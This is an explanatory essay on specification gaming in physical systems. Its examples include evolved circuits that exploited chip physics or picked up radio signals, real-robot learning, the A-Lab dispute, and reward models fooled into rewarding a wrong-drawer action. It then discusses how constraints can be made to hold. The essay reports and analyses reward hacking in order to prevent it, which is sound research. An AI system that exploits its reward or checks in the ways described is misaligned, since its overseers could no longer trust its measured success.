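The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The computer configured the chip with each string, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were descendants of high-ranking circuits, with an average of 2.7 random changes in each.

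A circuit's score was proportional to

|*k*₁*V*₁ − *k*₂*V*₂|,

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the total outputs during the 1-kilohertz and 10-kilohertz tones, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. A circuit that merely copies its input should score zero if the constants are equal, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But the measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two tones, so copying earned a small score, and the search got stuck there. Thompson had to make the constants differ by just under 1% to cancel the effect. So even in this experiment, on real hardware, the optimizer had gamed the first version of the score.

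With the corrected constants, the best circuit still mostly copied its input after 220 generations. After about 4,100 generations, it worked perfectly. Intermediate circuits produced waveforms that, according to Thompson, would seem absurd to a digital designer, because the cells were not behaving as logic gates. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

### Cells with no path to the output

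Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing the outputs of randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1 and keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells had to stay free, and some of these had no chain of connections leading to the output. Fixing one such cell severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbour used the result of its logical operation. Fixing some of the others caused stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

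Later measurements explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose exact delays matter. However, while the input is high, every part of the circuit is static, yet the output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping, at a level that depends on how long the input was high. Something in the chip must therefore change during that time without any gate switching. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, suggest the cause is parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of a circuit's parts to store a little charge. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips worked.

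### Temperature and location

Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range that the chip had experienced during the search. At 31°C, the output was steady for all tested frequencies above 4.5 kilohertz and below 1.6 kilohertz, which left a comfortable margin around both tones. Retellings tend to exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

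Outside that range, the errors were mild. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In each case, the output for one of the tones briefly pulsed to the wrong level.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score. The search restored perfect performance after 100 more generations, so the solution was easy to adapt to a new patch of silicon even though it had been fitted to the original one.

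Moving an evolved circuit to a different chip can disrupt it more. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the method on a modern FPGA after the manufacturer had discontinued Thompson's. They first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of one model, and its frequency varied by almost 6%. Then they evolved a circuit to produce a set number of pulses per second and tried it on three other chips. It produced no output on two and a completely different frequency on the third.

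On its original chip, that circuit reached the target count, but the pulses were irregularly spaced, and later counts were off by as much as 100 per second. The score depended only on the number of pulses counted in one second, so regular spacing did not improve it. Whitley and colleagues list the one-second test as one of several possible explanations for the instability.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a replication of Thompson's tone detector on a modern chip. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser version in a different physical medium, using tones of 100 hertz and 5 kilohertz. Only some of those attempts succeeded.

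### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave without any input. It was meant to run at 25 kilohertz without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency. The search could connect ten transistors in any combination through a board of programmable switches.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. If *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency and *f*ₜ the target, the score was

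*a* + *k*(*f*ₘᵢₙ/*f*ₘₐₓ)(*f*ₜ − |*f*ₜ − *f*|)

for frequencies above 60 hertz, and *a* alone otherwise. Here *k* is a constant, and *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds. A steady 25-kilohertz wave earns the full frequency bonus. One that wanders between 20 and 30 kilohertz around the same average earns two thirds of it.

The 60-hertz threshold excluded hum from the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 hertz. Layzell had therefore foreseen that a stray signal might be mistaken for an oscillation.

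Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. But Bird and Layzell report that some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. An oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, showed that their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, apparently using the board's copper tracks as an aerial. The signals earned a good score because they were steady enough over 2 milliseconds and just strong enough to register on the frequency meter, which responded to anything above 10 millivolts.

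Measuring equipment could become part of a circuit too. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had been their path to ground. A simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistor confirmed this.

Some of the true oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains, apparently because of a tiny disturbance in the power supply. When Layzell loaded the circuits again, they oscillated whether the iron was on or off, but they failed if the computer set the board's switches in a different order. This suggests that they depended on some initial condition, such as a leftover charge.

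### Which of these is gaming?

The radio is a clear case of specification gaming. Layzell wanted an oscillator, but the search found an amplifier that scored like one because the formula rewarded noise and there were radio waves in the room. A longer test might have exposed the fluctuating frequency, and a metal enclosure might have blocked the radio waves.

Thompson's circuit distinguished the tones, as he wanted, and he had deliberately left the search free to use any property of the silicon. But if a manufacturer had run the same search to find a design for a million chips, a circuit that worked on only one of them would have scored perfectly and been useless. Whether the result counts as gaming therefore depends on what the designer wanted, which can't be determined from the chip's physics.

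As a remedy that would suit the manufacturer, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This resembles domain randomization, but uses real chips instead of simulators.

The circuits that needed an oscilloscope are closer to the radio. They performed well only while the instrument was present, so they would have disappointed anyone who wanted to use them elsewhere. The soldering iron case is different because the iron contributed nothing to the score. The circuits in that case had a weakness that the test never revealed, which is a failure of robustness but not an exploit.

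People can also come to value a result they didn't ask for. Bird and Layzell describe the radio as only the second device to construct a new kind of sensor for itself. They credit the first to Gordon Pask, who in 1958 demonstrated metal threads growing in a chemical solution. Pask could train such a device in about half a day to distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say there is no objective way to distinguish them. For these circuits, it helps to ask whether the designer would have accepted the result for its original purpose after learning how it worked. Layzell would not have used the radio as an oscillator, however interesting it was.

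None of these circuits broke a physical law or got past a physical barrier. Dharna and colleagues still count the radio as a case where a system breaks its intended constraints. The intended constraint was presumably that the signal should come from the circuit itself, but nothing in the apparatus enforced it.

### A failure of abstraction

Krakovna and colleagues use the term "failure of abstraction" for the gap in a designer's simplified picture of the world that makes a simulator exploit possible. To show that the problem isn't limited to simulators, they imagine a traffic management system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no security holes. Designers often make such assumptions without realizing it because the detail never occurred to them, and this becomes more likely as tasks grow more complex.

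The traffic system is hypothetical, but the radio is a real example. NERO's developers assumed that robots could not climb walls, but an error in the game engine let them. Layzell's scoring relied on the assumption that a steady high-frequency signal came from an oscillator, but computers in the laboratory also produced such signals. In both cases, the search exploited the false assumption by keeping whatever scored well.

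In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) explain why engineers can usually rely on such simplified pictures. Digital designers treat a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Real transistors pass through intermediate states, so designers add a clock or some other coordination that makes each part of the circuit wait until the others have settled. This forces the hardware to match the on/off description, which is no longer guaranteed to be accurate if the clock is removed.

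Before the tone experiment, Thompson and colleagues had evolved an oscillator from 100 simulated logic gates, each with its own random delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds. It oscillated at about 4 kilohertz, compared with 18 megahertz for the best circuit in the first generation. When they changed the delays, it performed no better than a random circuit. They predicted that evolution on a real chip would exploit the hardware's detailed physics in the same way, including stray capacitance and interference between neighbouring parts.

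The evidence therefore supports the view that optimizers can exploit unmodelled properties of real hardware in the same way as simulator bugs. But a failure of abstraction only makes an unexpected solution possible, and does not determine whether that solution is bad. Thompson's circuit and the radio both relied on such a failure.

Real hardware eliminates exploits that depend on physically impossible behaviour, such as a simulated cube that gains energy from nothing and flies off at 63 metres per second. But a simulator contains only the effects that somebody programmed. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation's author must decide in advance how its sensors and surroundings can interact. A simulated circuit could not have become a radio unless someone had put radio waves into the simulation.

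### Learning to walk on a real robot

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) tested learning without a simulator on a robot they built as a real version of a popular simulated benchmark. The robot, also called the Open Ant, weighs 1.2 kilograms and has four legs and eight motors. An overhead camera tracked its position, and the reward at each step was the distance it had moved in the required direction. When the robot left a circle with a 30-centimetre radius, the required direction switched to point back to the centre, so nobody had to carry the robot back to the start.

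Two quite different learning algorithms taught the robot to walk in about an hour. The simpler one chose among eight hand-designed leg movements and reached 2 to 4 centimetres per second. The other set all eight joint positions directly, within limits. All 15 trials, each 80 minutes long, produced some form of competent walking. People occasionally had to intervene, mostly to untangle the robot from its cables.

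The researchers also trained policies in MuJoCo. Early policies earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which moved it forward in the simulator but not on the real floor. To fix this, the researchers sent rapid motor commands to the simulated robot and adjusted the softness and damping of its contacts until it no longer slid. They then trained at least 2,304 new policies, chose about ten to cover simulated speeds from 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and tried them on the real robot.

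All of these policies walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation ranked only sixth on the real robot. We would expect this from selection for model error, but each policy had only one ten-minute test, so chance may explain some of the change in ranking.

Lupu and colleagues conclude that learning directly on hardware avoids simulator exploits because the optimizer works with the system's true dynamics. This must be right in the narrow sense, but their reward counted only progress, so it would have rewarded jittering equally if jittering had moved the real robot. The real floor ruled out this one unwanted gait only because the gait didn't work there. Some small toys do travel this way, by vibrating on angled bristles.

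The real dynamics also changed during training. Walking gradually wore holes in the robot's feet, and the researchers had to fit them with flexible plastic "socks". The feet also ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which altered the friction. The simulated benchmark subtracts points for large actions, but the real robot's reward had no such term, so a gait that destroyed the feet lost no points as long as the robot kept moving. A real robot can therefore suffer damage that its reward leaves out, though this wasn't necessarily an exploit, since nobody showed that damaging the feet raised the score.

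### Two robots built to the same design

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy trained on one real machine works on another. Their robot plays old video games, using a camera to capture the screen and three motors to move an ordinary joystick. The researchers trained policies on six games for six hours each, then tested them on the same robot and on a second robot and joystick of the same design.

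The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, especially in games that require precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Performance improved in the two games where the researchers let learning continue on the second robot.

Training on a real machine therefore removes the gap between simulation and reality only for that machine. If the designer wants a policy for a thousand robots, the training robot is an imperfect model of the other 999. The Pong policy had adapted to the timing of one robot, much as Thompson's circuit had adapted to one patch of silicon. This needn't be gaming, because the policy had learned to play on the first robot. But its score there overstated how well it would play on the second.

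The robot also needed protection from damage as it learned. Plastic gears wore out, screws came loose, and the joystick failed after extended use because the robot's movements were jerky. The researchers fitted metal gears, smoothed the motion, and added a "high-current reflex", which releases a motor for a millisecond whenever its current exceeds 1.2 amps. Javed and colleagues suggest that such reflexes could keep other learning robots from damaging themselves. Although the reflex protects physical gears, it is a modelled constraint because it depends on a measured current and a threshold in a program.

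### How many chances did the optimizer have?

Researchers have reported few exploits from robots that learn on hardware. This may be because real physics offers fewer opportunities, or because the optimizers have made far fewer attempts.

In the Open Ant experiments, the 15 learning trials on real robots lasted 20 hours in total. The 2,304 policies in simulation each trained for the equivalent of about 13 hours, which adds up to roughly three and a half years of robot time, about 1,500 times as much. If an exploit appeared in one training run out of a hundred, the chance of seeing it in 15 runs would be only 14%.

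The hardware searches were also narrower. One algorithm could choose only among eight prepared movements, and the other could move each knee only within a 20-degree range and each hip within a 45-degree range. The robot's joint limits and shape kept its legs from colliding, so it could not hook them together as the simulated walker did. Researchers have good reason to set such limits, since random movements can break a robot, but the limits may also rule out exploits.

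Both restrictions were weaker in evolvable hardware. No configuration of Thompson's chip could damage it, so the search could try anything. The search tested about 250,000 circuits at five seconds each. Layzell's board took less than 1 millisecond to configure, 5 milliseconds to settle and 2 milliseconds to measure, so it could in principle have tested as many circuits in little more than half an hour.

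The 2-millisecond measurement that made the trials fast also let a fluctuating radio signal pass as a steady one. Shortening each trial gives the optimizer more attempts but weakens the test.

Hardware trials are getting faster. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each circuit and called this delay by far their biggest obstacle. A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. Robots can't speed up in the same way, because gravity and their motors limit how fast they can step, but a laboratory can run many of them at once. The small number of exploits seen on robots so far is therefore weak evidence about what a longer or broader search would find.

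## Does real physics protect the measurement of success?

A robot that learns on real hardware can't exploit errors in simulated physics, but its reward still comes from equipment and software that somebody chose. Suppose a robot earns a point each time it picks up a can. The point depends on a chain with four links:

1. **Event:** the fingers close around the can and lift it.
2. **Sensor:** an encoder measures a gap of 66 millimetres between the fingers.
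3. **Interpretation:** a program concludes that the gripper is holding a can, because the cans are 66 millimetres wide and an empty gripper closes completely.
4. **Number:** the program adds one point.

Real physics fixes only the first link. The sensor also obeys physical laws, but those laws don't guarantee that a reading of 66 millimetres means the gripper has a secure hold on a can. A box of the same width would give the same reading, and so would a can that is about to slip. *Physical AI* notes that a closed gripper doesn't by itself confirm a secure grasp. The last link can also fail when the others work. If the robot picks up a can, puts it down and picks it up again all day, every reading and every conclusion is correct, but the designer ends up with only one can.

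An optimizer can't change how cans behave, but it can favour any behaviour that produces the right reading. Layzell's search, for example, favoured circuits whose radio signals the fitness function counted as oscillation. A steel plate stops an arm without relying on a reading, so what makes a physical constraint reliable doesn't automatically make a physical reward reliable.

### "Nature is our RL environment"

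Some AI companies nevertheless hope that real experiments will provide a reward that is much harder to game. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and the physicist Ekin Doğuş Çubuk founded Periodic Labs in 2025. The company wants AI models to design new materials and learn from the results of making them. In its first laboratory, robots are meant to mix and heat powders. In *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Fedus says that "Nature is our RL [reinforcement learning] environment". The company treats experiment as the ground truth, he says, and corrects its simulators when they don't match the results. Çubuk says that the signal from measured properties is "hard to hack".

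Investors have made stronger claims. a16z, which led Periodic Labs' first funding round, writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that after synthesizing a material, "you know definitively whether you were right". Another investor, Zhan, contrasts such experiments in *The RL Environment Land Grab* with training environments that people build, which he calls "gameable by construction".

There is good reason to hope that real physics protects the measurement of success. The alternative is often a model trained to predict which answers people will prefer, and such a model may accept anything that sounds right. Fedus recalls that the reward for early versions of ChatGPT encouraged friendly, helpful answers but couldn't detect incorrect mathematics. Training on scientific papers doesn't solve the problem either. One of the company's engineers found published values of a single physical property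 that spanned many orders of magnitude, and a model that learns from them can at best reproduce the spread.

An experiment can refute a prediction that every available judge would accept. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a project in which an AI system planned 384 experiments and chemists adjusted the plan. The intended reaction failed because nearly all of the experiments combined two incompatible ingredients, which neither the chemists nor the AI system had noticed. One experiment without the problematic ingredient worked. The team then replaced that ingredient and succeeded in 37 of 96 further attempts.

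Periodic Labs has also chosen a goal that should be relatively easy to check. A superconductor conducts electricity without resistance below its critical temperature. In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, Pandey describes rewarding a model for raising that temperature. The record at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin. Çubuk adds that the critical temperature usually depends more on the crystal itself than on small defects in the sample.

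But the reward would still depend on how success is measured. To measure resistance, a laboratory can pass a current through a sample and measure the voltage across it. The voltage is zero if the sample is superconducting, but also if the sample has cracked and no current is flowing. An optimizer rewarded for zero voltage could therefore learn to make brittle samples. Checking the current would catch this, and the laboratory could also test whether the sample expels a magnetic field, as superconductors do. Several independent measurements may well make the reward hard to hack, but much of that protection comes from the people who chose them.

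In June 2026, Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* credited the company with early commercial traction rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough, so the company's claim about rewards remains largely untested. Other sciences may offer weaker signals. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy, with each test only partially informative.

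### New materials or old ones?

Çubuk also co-authored a paper at the centre of the best-known dispute about automated experiments, which describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

The A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them, grind up the product and scan it with X-rays. The layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, so each structure gives a pattern of peaks. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how software used this pattern to determine whether each attempt had succeeded. A neural network proposed which compounds were in the sample. A second program then adjusted the proposed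 crystal structures, for example by changing the spacing of their atoms, to make the calculated pattern match the measured one as closely as possible. This is called Rietveld refinement. The attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the sample. Otherwise the A-Lab tried another recipe, until it had none left.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 syntheses that the original paper classed as full successes. In 18 of them, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly. The most common problem, in 24 cases, was that the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one. In a disordered crystal, two metals share the same positions at random instead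 of each having its own, as they do in an ordered crystal.

For example, one target contained magnesium, nickel and oxygen. If the metals had been ordered, the pattern would have had an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but there was none. The spacing of the atoms matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. That spacing is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, so it should be about 4.203 in a mixture with one quarter nickel, which is what the A-Lab's data gave. The sample had the right ingredients in the right proportions, but chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

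In other cases, X-rays could hardly have settled the question. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so an ordered compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen gives nearly the same pattern as a known disordered one. Leeman and colleagues note that this compound and four others on the A-Lab's list are related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. They also warn that many different structures can in theory produce identical patterns, so even an excellent fit doesn't prove a structure is correct.

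Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded to early criticism in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. According to Helix (2026), the team replied that "novel" meant missing from its own databases, which were not exhaustive.

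The team later refitted the patterns by hand and corrected the paper, which now reports 36 successes out of 57 targets and four more whose outcome can't be determined from X-rays alone. For each of the 36, Szymanski and colleagues say they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. But they count a partially disordered version of a target as a success, and they acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. So the dispute is partly about what the A-Lab had made and partly about what should count as success.

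This was an error of interpretation rather than reward gaming. There is no evidence that the A-Lab searched for recipes whose products its software would misread. It tried only 353 recipes, about six per target, and 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes that models had based on published ones. The refinement program was trained by reinforcement learning to make calculated patterns match measured ones, but gaming that objective would have produced suspiciously good fits, and Leeman and colleagues found that half the fits were very poor.

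But a stronger optimizer could exploit the same error. If the software can't distinguish a new ordered compound from an old disordered one, a recipe for the old one scores just as well. Automated laboratories also allow more attempts. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

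### The wrong drawer

Clear cases of gaming have come from rewards based on images. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots using people's judgements of short video clips. One simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This trick didn't depend on an error in the simulated physics, and a real robot hand could do the same in front of a real camera.

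Many researchers now use learned models instead of people to judge such videos. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) tested what happens when a robot's policy trains against one of these models, Robometer, which estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded from eight frames of video and an instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed to do this but pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, at least 20 millimetres further.

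They started with a policy that seldom succeeded and trained copies of it in simulation. Some copies trained on Robometer's score, and others on true task completion, which the simulator could read from the position of the drawer. The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm, without further training, for 120 trials per condition:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
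|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate, but it also nearly tripled the rate of wrong-object failures, because Robometer gave high scores to opening the wrong drawer. The rate of these failures differed by 14.2 percentage points between the two rewards, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The arm was moving a real drawer, so the behaviour did not depend on a simulator error.

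The training took place in simulation, so the experiment doesn't directly show what a policy would learn on the real arm. But Luo and colleagues also used Robometer to score videos of the real trials. The initial policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its trials, so training on the real arm would probably have encouraged the same failure.

### Why success and failure grew together

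Robometer scored the wrong drawer slightly lower than the right one. In simulation, the initial policy's successes averaged 0.64 and its wrong-object failures averaged 0.61. The average across all its attempts was 0.32 because most achieved little and scored much lower. Training replaced these low-scoring attempts with both successes and wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard formula. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. If *p*₀ is the initial probability of an attempt and *r* is its reward, the best new probability is proportional to

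*p*₀ exp(*r*/*β*).

With a large *β*, which allows only small changes, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average.

The initial policy's simulated attempts were 17% successes, 14% wrong-object failures and 69% other failures. The averages above imply that the other failures scored about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its type and *β* were 0.5, successes would rise to about 30%, wrong-object failures would rise to about 23%, and other failures would fall to 47%. After training, the measured rates were about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures.

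Two common checks miss the problem. The first is whether the policy's success rate rises during training, and it did. The second is whether the reward model, Robometer, can tell successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, this drops to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Only about one in six failures involved the wrong object, so these cases had little effect on the overall figure.

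A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, led to the same pattern. This seems to happen because the models recognize the kind of task but not which object the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

The formula also correctly predicted the effect of training in another simulated task, where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the target. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase in one of three arrangements, where Robometer gave them an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.55 for correct stacks. Training raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated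 them in the other two.

Stronger optimization can also make success fall. In a version of the drawer task where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences that determined its movements, one training method concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences. Wrong-object failures became prevalent, and success declined while the score rose. A pair of rewards is hackable when this kind of reversal is possible.

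### Putting the drawer back

Luo and colleagues fixed the reward without changing Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's final state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and generated the images again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer back in place and the middle drawer still closed, so Robometer had no progress to reward.

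The average score of the initial policy's wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. On the real arm, policies trained with this reward succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%, about the same as policies trained on true task completion.

Regenerating the images without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object had moved. It failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

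The repair depends on a simulator, which stores the position of every object and can move one without moving the others. A designer who trains on a real cabinet has only the video. Luo and colleagues suggest that a person could watch the initial policy's attempts, label the wrong-object failures and check whether the reward model scores them above average. Their checks used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. This would reveal the problem before training, but to fix it the designer could attach a position sensor to each drawer, which would directly measure which drawer had opened and how far.

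## Can a modelled constraint be made to hold?

Simulated robots have climbed walls, and robots that should have fallen have stayed upright in a learned simulator. These cases show that modelled constraints can fail, but not that they all must, because an inaccurate model can still enforce a limit.

### Errors on the safe side

A modelled constraint holds in reality if and only if every behaviour the model permits is acceptable in the world. The model can exclude many acceptable behaviours and still meet this condition.

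Suppose a delivery robot must always be able to stop within 1.5 metres. If it brakes by locking its wheels, its stopping distance is

*v*²/(2*μg*),

where *v* is its speed, *μ* the friction between the wheels and the floor, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The real friction is 0.4. A model with a friction of 0.8 permits a speed of 4 metres per second, because it predicts a stop in 1.0 metre, but the real robot needs 2.0 metres. A model with a friction of 0.3 limits the speed to about 3.0 metres per second, and the real robot stops in 1.1 metres.

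The second model is also wrong, but it errs on the safe side. The direction of the error matters more than its size. A friction coefficient of 0.5 is as close to the true value as 0.3, but it permits a speed of 3.8 metres per second, at which the robot needs 1.9 metres to stop.

A policy that earns reward for speed will drive at exactly the permitted 3.0 metres per second. As long as the controller enforces that limit, the robot will still stop in time. Further searching won't find an unsafe speed that the model permits, because this model's error only removes options.

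Whether a low or high estimate is safer depends on the requirement. A gripper holding a 1-newton object between two fingers needs to press with 1.25 newtons per finger if the coefficient of friction is 0.4. If the designer cautiously assumes 0.3, the gripper will press with about 1.7 newtons. That makes it less likely to drop the object, but if the object cracks at 1.5 newtons, the extra force will break it. A designer who has to prevent both needs a low estimate of friction to avoid dropping the object and a high estimate to avoid cracking it.

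The condition also covers only what the constraint requires, so a robot that always stops within 1.5 metres can still deliver every parcel to the wrong address.

### Training in many simulators

With domain randomization, the simulator draws a new friction coefficient for each training episode, so the designer doesn't have to pick one and the policy has to cope with all of them. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analysed what this can guarantee. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds and assume that the real world is one of them. Training finds the policy with the best average value across the set. The "sim-to-real gap" is the difference between this policy's value in the real world and that of the best policy for that world.

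For a set of *M* worlds and a task of *H* steps, they prove that the gap is at most of the order of

*D*√(*M*³*H* log(*MH*)),

where *D* limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of *H*. If a task is 100 times as long, the bound on the total loss is about 10 times as large, so the bound on the loss per step is a tenth of what it was. To achieve this, the policy needs a memory, because it has to work out which world it is in, for instance from how quickly the robot slows down the first time it brakes.

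When the friction can take any value in a range, the bound also depends on how likely training is to draw a simulator close to reality. Doubling the width of the range can halve that probability and double the bound.

The theorem is less useful for safety because it assumes a finite *D*, which excludes the irreversible accidents that constraints are often meant to prevent. If a robot drives down a staircase and can't get back up, no finite *D* exists. Chen and colleagues prove that without a limit on *D*, the gap can grow in proportion to *H*, the worst possible rate.

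The theorem also concerns average value, and a good average can include violations. Suppose half the training floors have a friction of 0.4 and half have 0.8, and the robot can't tell them apart before it has to stop. It can drive at 3.4 metres per second, which is safe on both floors, or at 4, which is safe only on the floor with more friction. It earns one point per metre per second and loses one point for overshooting. The faster speed averages 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 points and the safe speed earns 3.4, so training selects the faster one. If the real floor is the slippery one, the robot overshoots every time. A larger penalty would reverse the choice, but then the designer is again relying on the size of the penalty to prevent violations.

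Results depend heavily on the range of simulators. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) adjusted the range according to how well the resulting policies did in a second simulator, which stood in for reality. This improved performance over a default range by an average of 102% for a simulated hopping robot and 80% for a walking one. Muratore and colleagues made similar adjustments using returns from a real pendulum and robot arm. They point out that a fixed range assumes the designer already knows how uncertain the parameters are.

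### Correcting the model with real data

Calibration reduces the error in the model. In the simplest case, an engineer drives the robot at 2 metres per second, brakes, and measures a stopping distance of 0.51 metres, which corresponds to a friction coefficient of 0.4. If repeated stops vary between 0.48 and 0.56 metres, the longest corresponds to a coefficient of only 0.36. The engineer would use the average for accurate predictions, but the longest stop is a better starting point for a constraint, although the next stop may be longer still.

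Contact between a robot hand and an object is much harder to calibrate. Correcting one number sometimes works. For example, lowering a threshold in PhysX stopped the simulator from ejecting cans from baskets. But Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* that adjusting a few parameters such as mass and friction is generally not enough, because many contact errors depend on the state of the hand and object.

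They instead trained a neural network to predict how an object would move in a robot's hand. The network learned first from thousands of simulated movements and then from a smaller number of real ones, in which fingertip sensors registered whether the hand was touching the object. They counted a prediction as successful if it put the object within 5 centimetres of its actual final position. With a single object, the success rate was 73.7%, compared with 52.6% for a network trained only on real data. With multiple objects, the rates were 64.7% and 47.1%.

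This substantially improves prediction but falls well short of a constraint. Even if a designer kept every object 5 centimetres away from a forbidden zone, the single-object predictions would be wrong by more than that margin about a quarter of the time. An optimizer might also favour the movements with these larger errors. Jing and colleagues add that errors still accumulate over long predictions, and that an on-off touch signal omits the direction of slip and the distribution of force.

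### Overriding unsafe commands

A safety filter checks each command from the policy before it reaches the motors and changes any that could lead to a violation. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robust filter as one that keeps the system safe against every disturbance in a bounded set. The set includes model errors and outside forces, and the guarantee applies only to disturbances within it.

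Many filters use a control barrier function *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. In the version that *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) presents, the filter permits a command only if

*h*(predicted next state) − *c* ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h*(current state),

where *c* is a safety margin and *γ* limits how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy requested.

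Suppose *h* is the distance in metres to a person who is standing still, *γ* is 0.1 and each step lasts a tenth of a second. At a distance of 1 metre and with no margin, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second, which brings it 10 centimetres closer in one step. If the real robot can move up to 2 centimetres further per step than the model predicts, the designer sets the margin *c* to 0.02. The permitted speed falls to 0.8 metres per second, and even the worst step leaves the robot 90 centimetres away.

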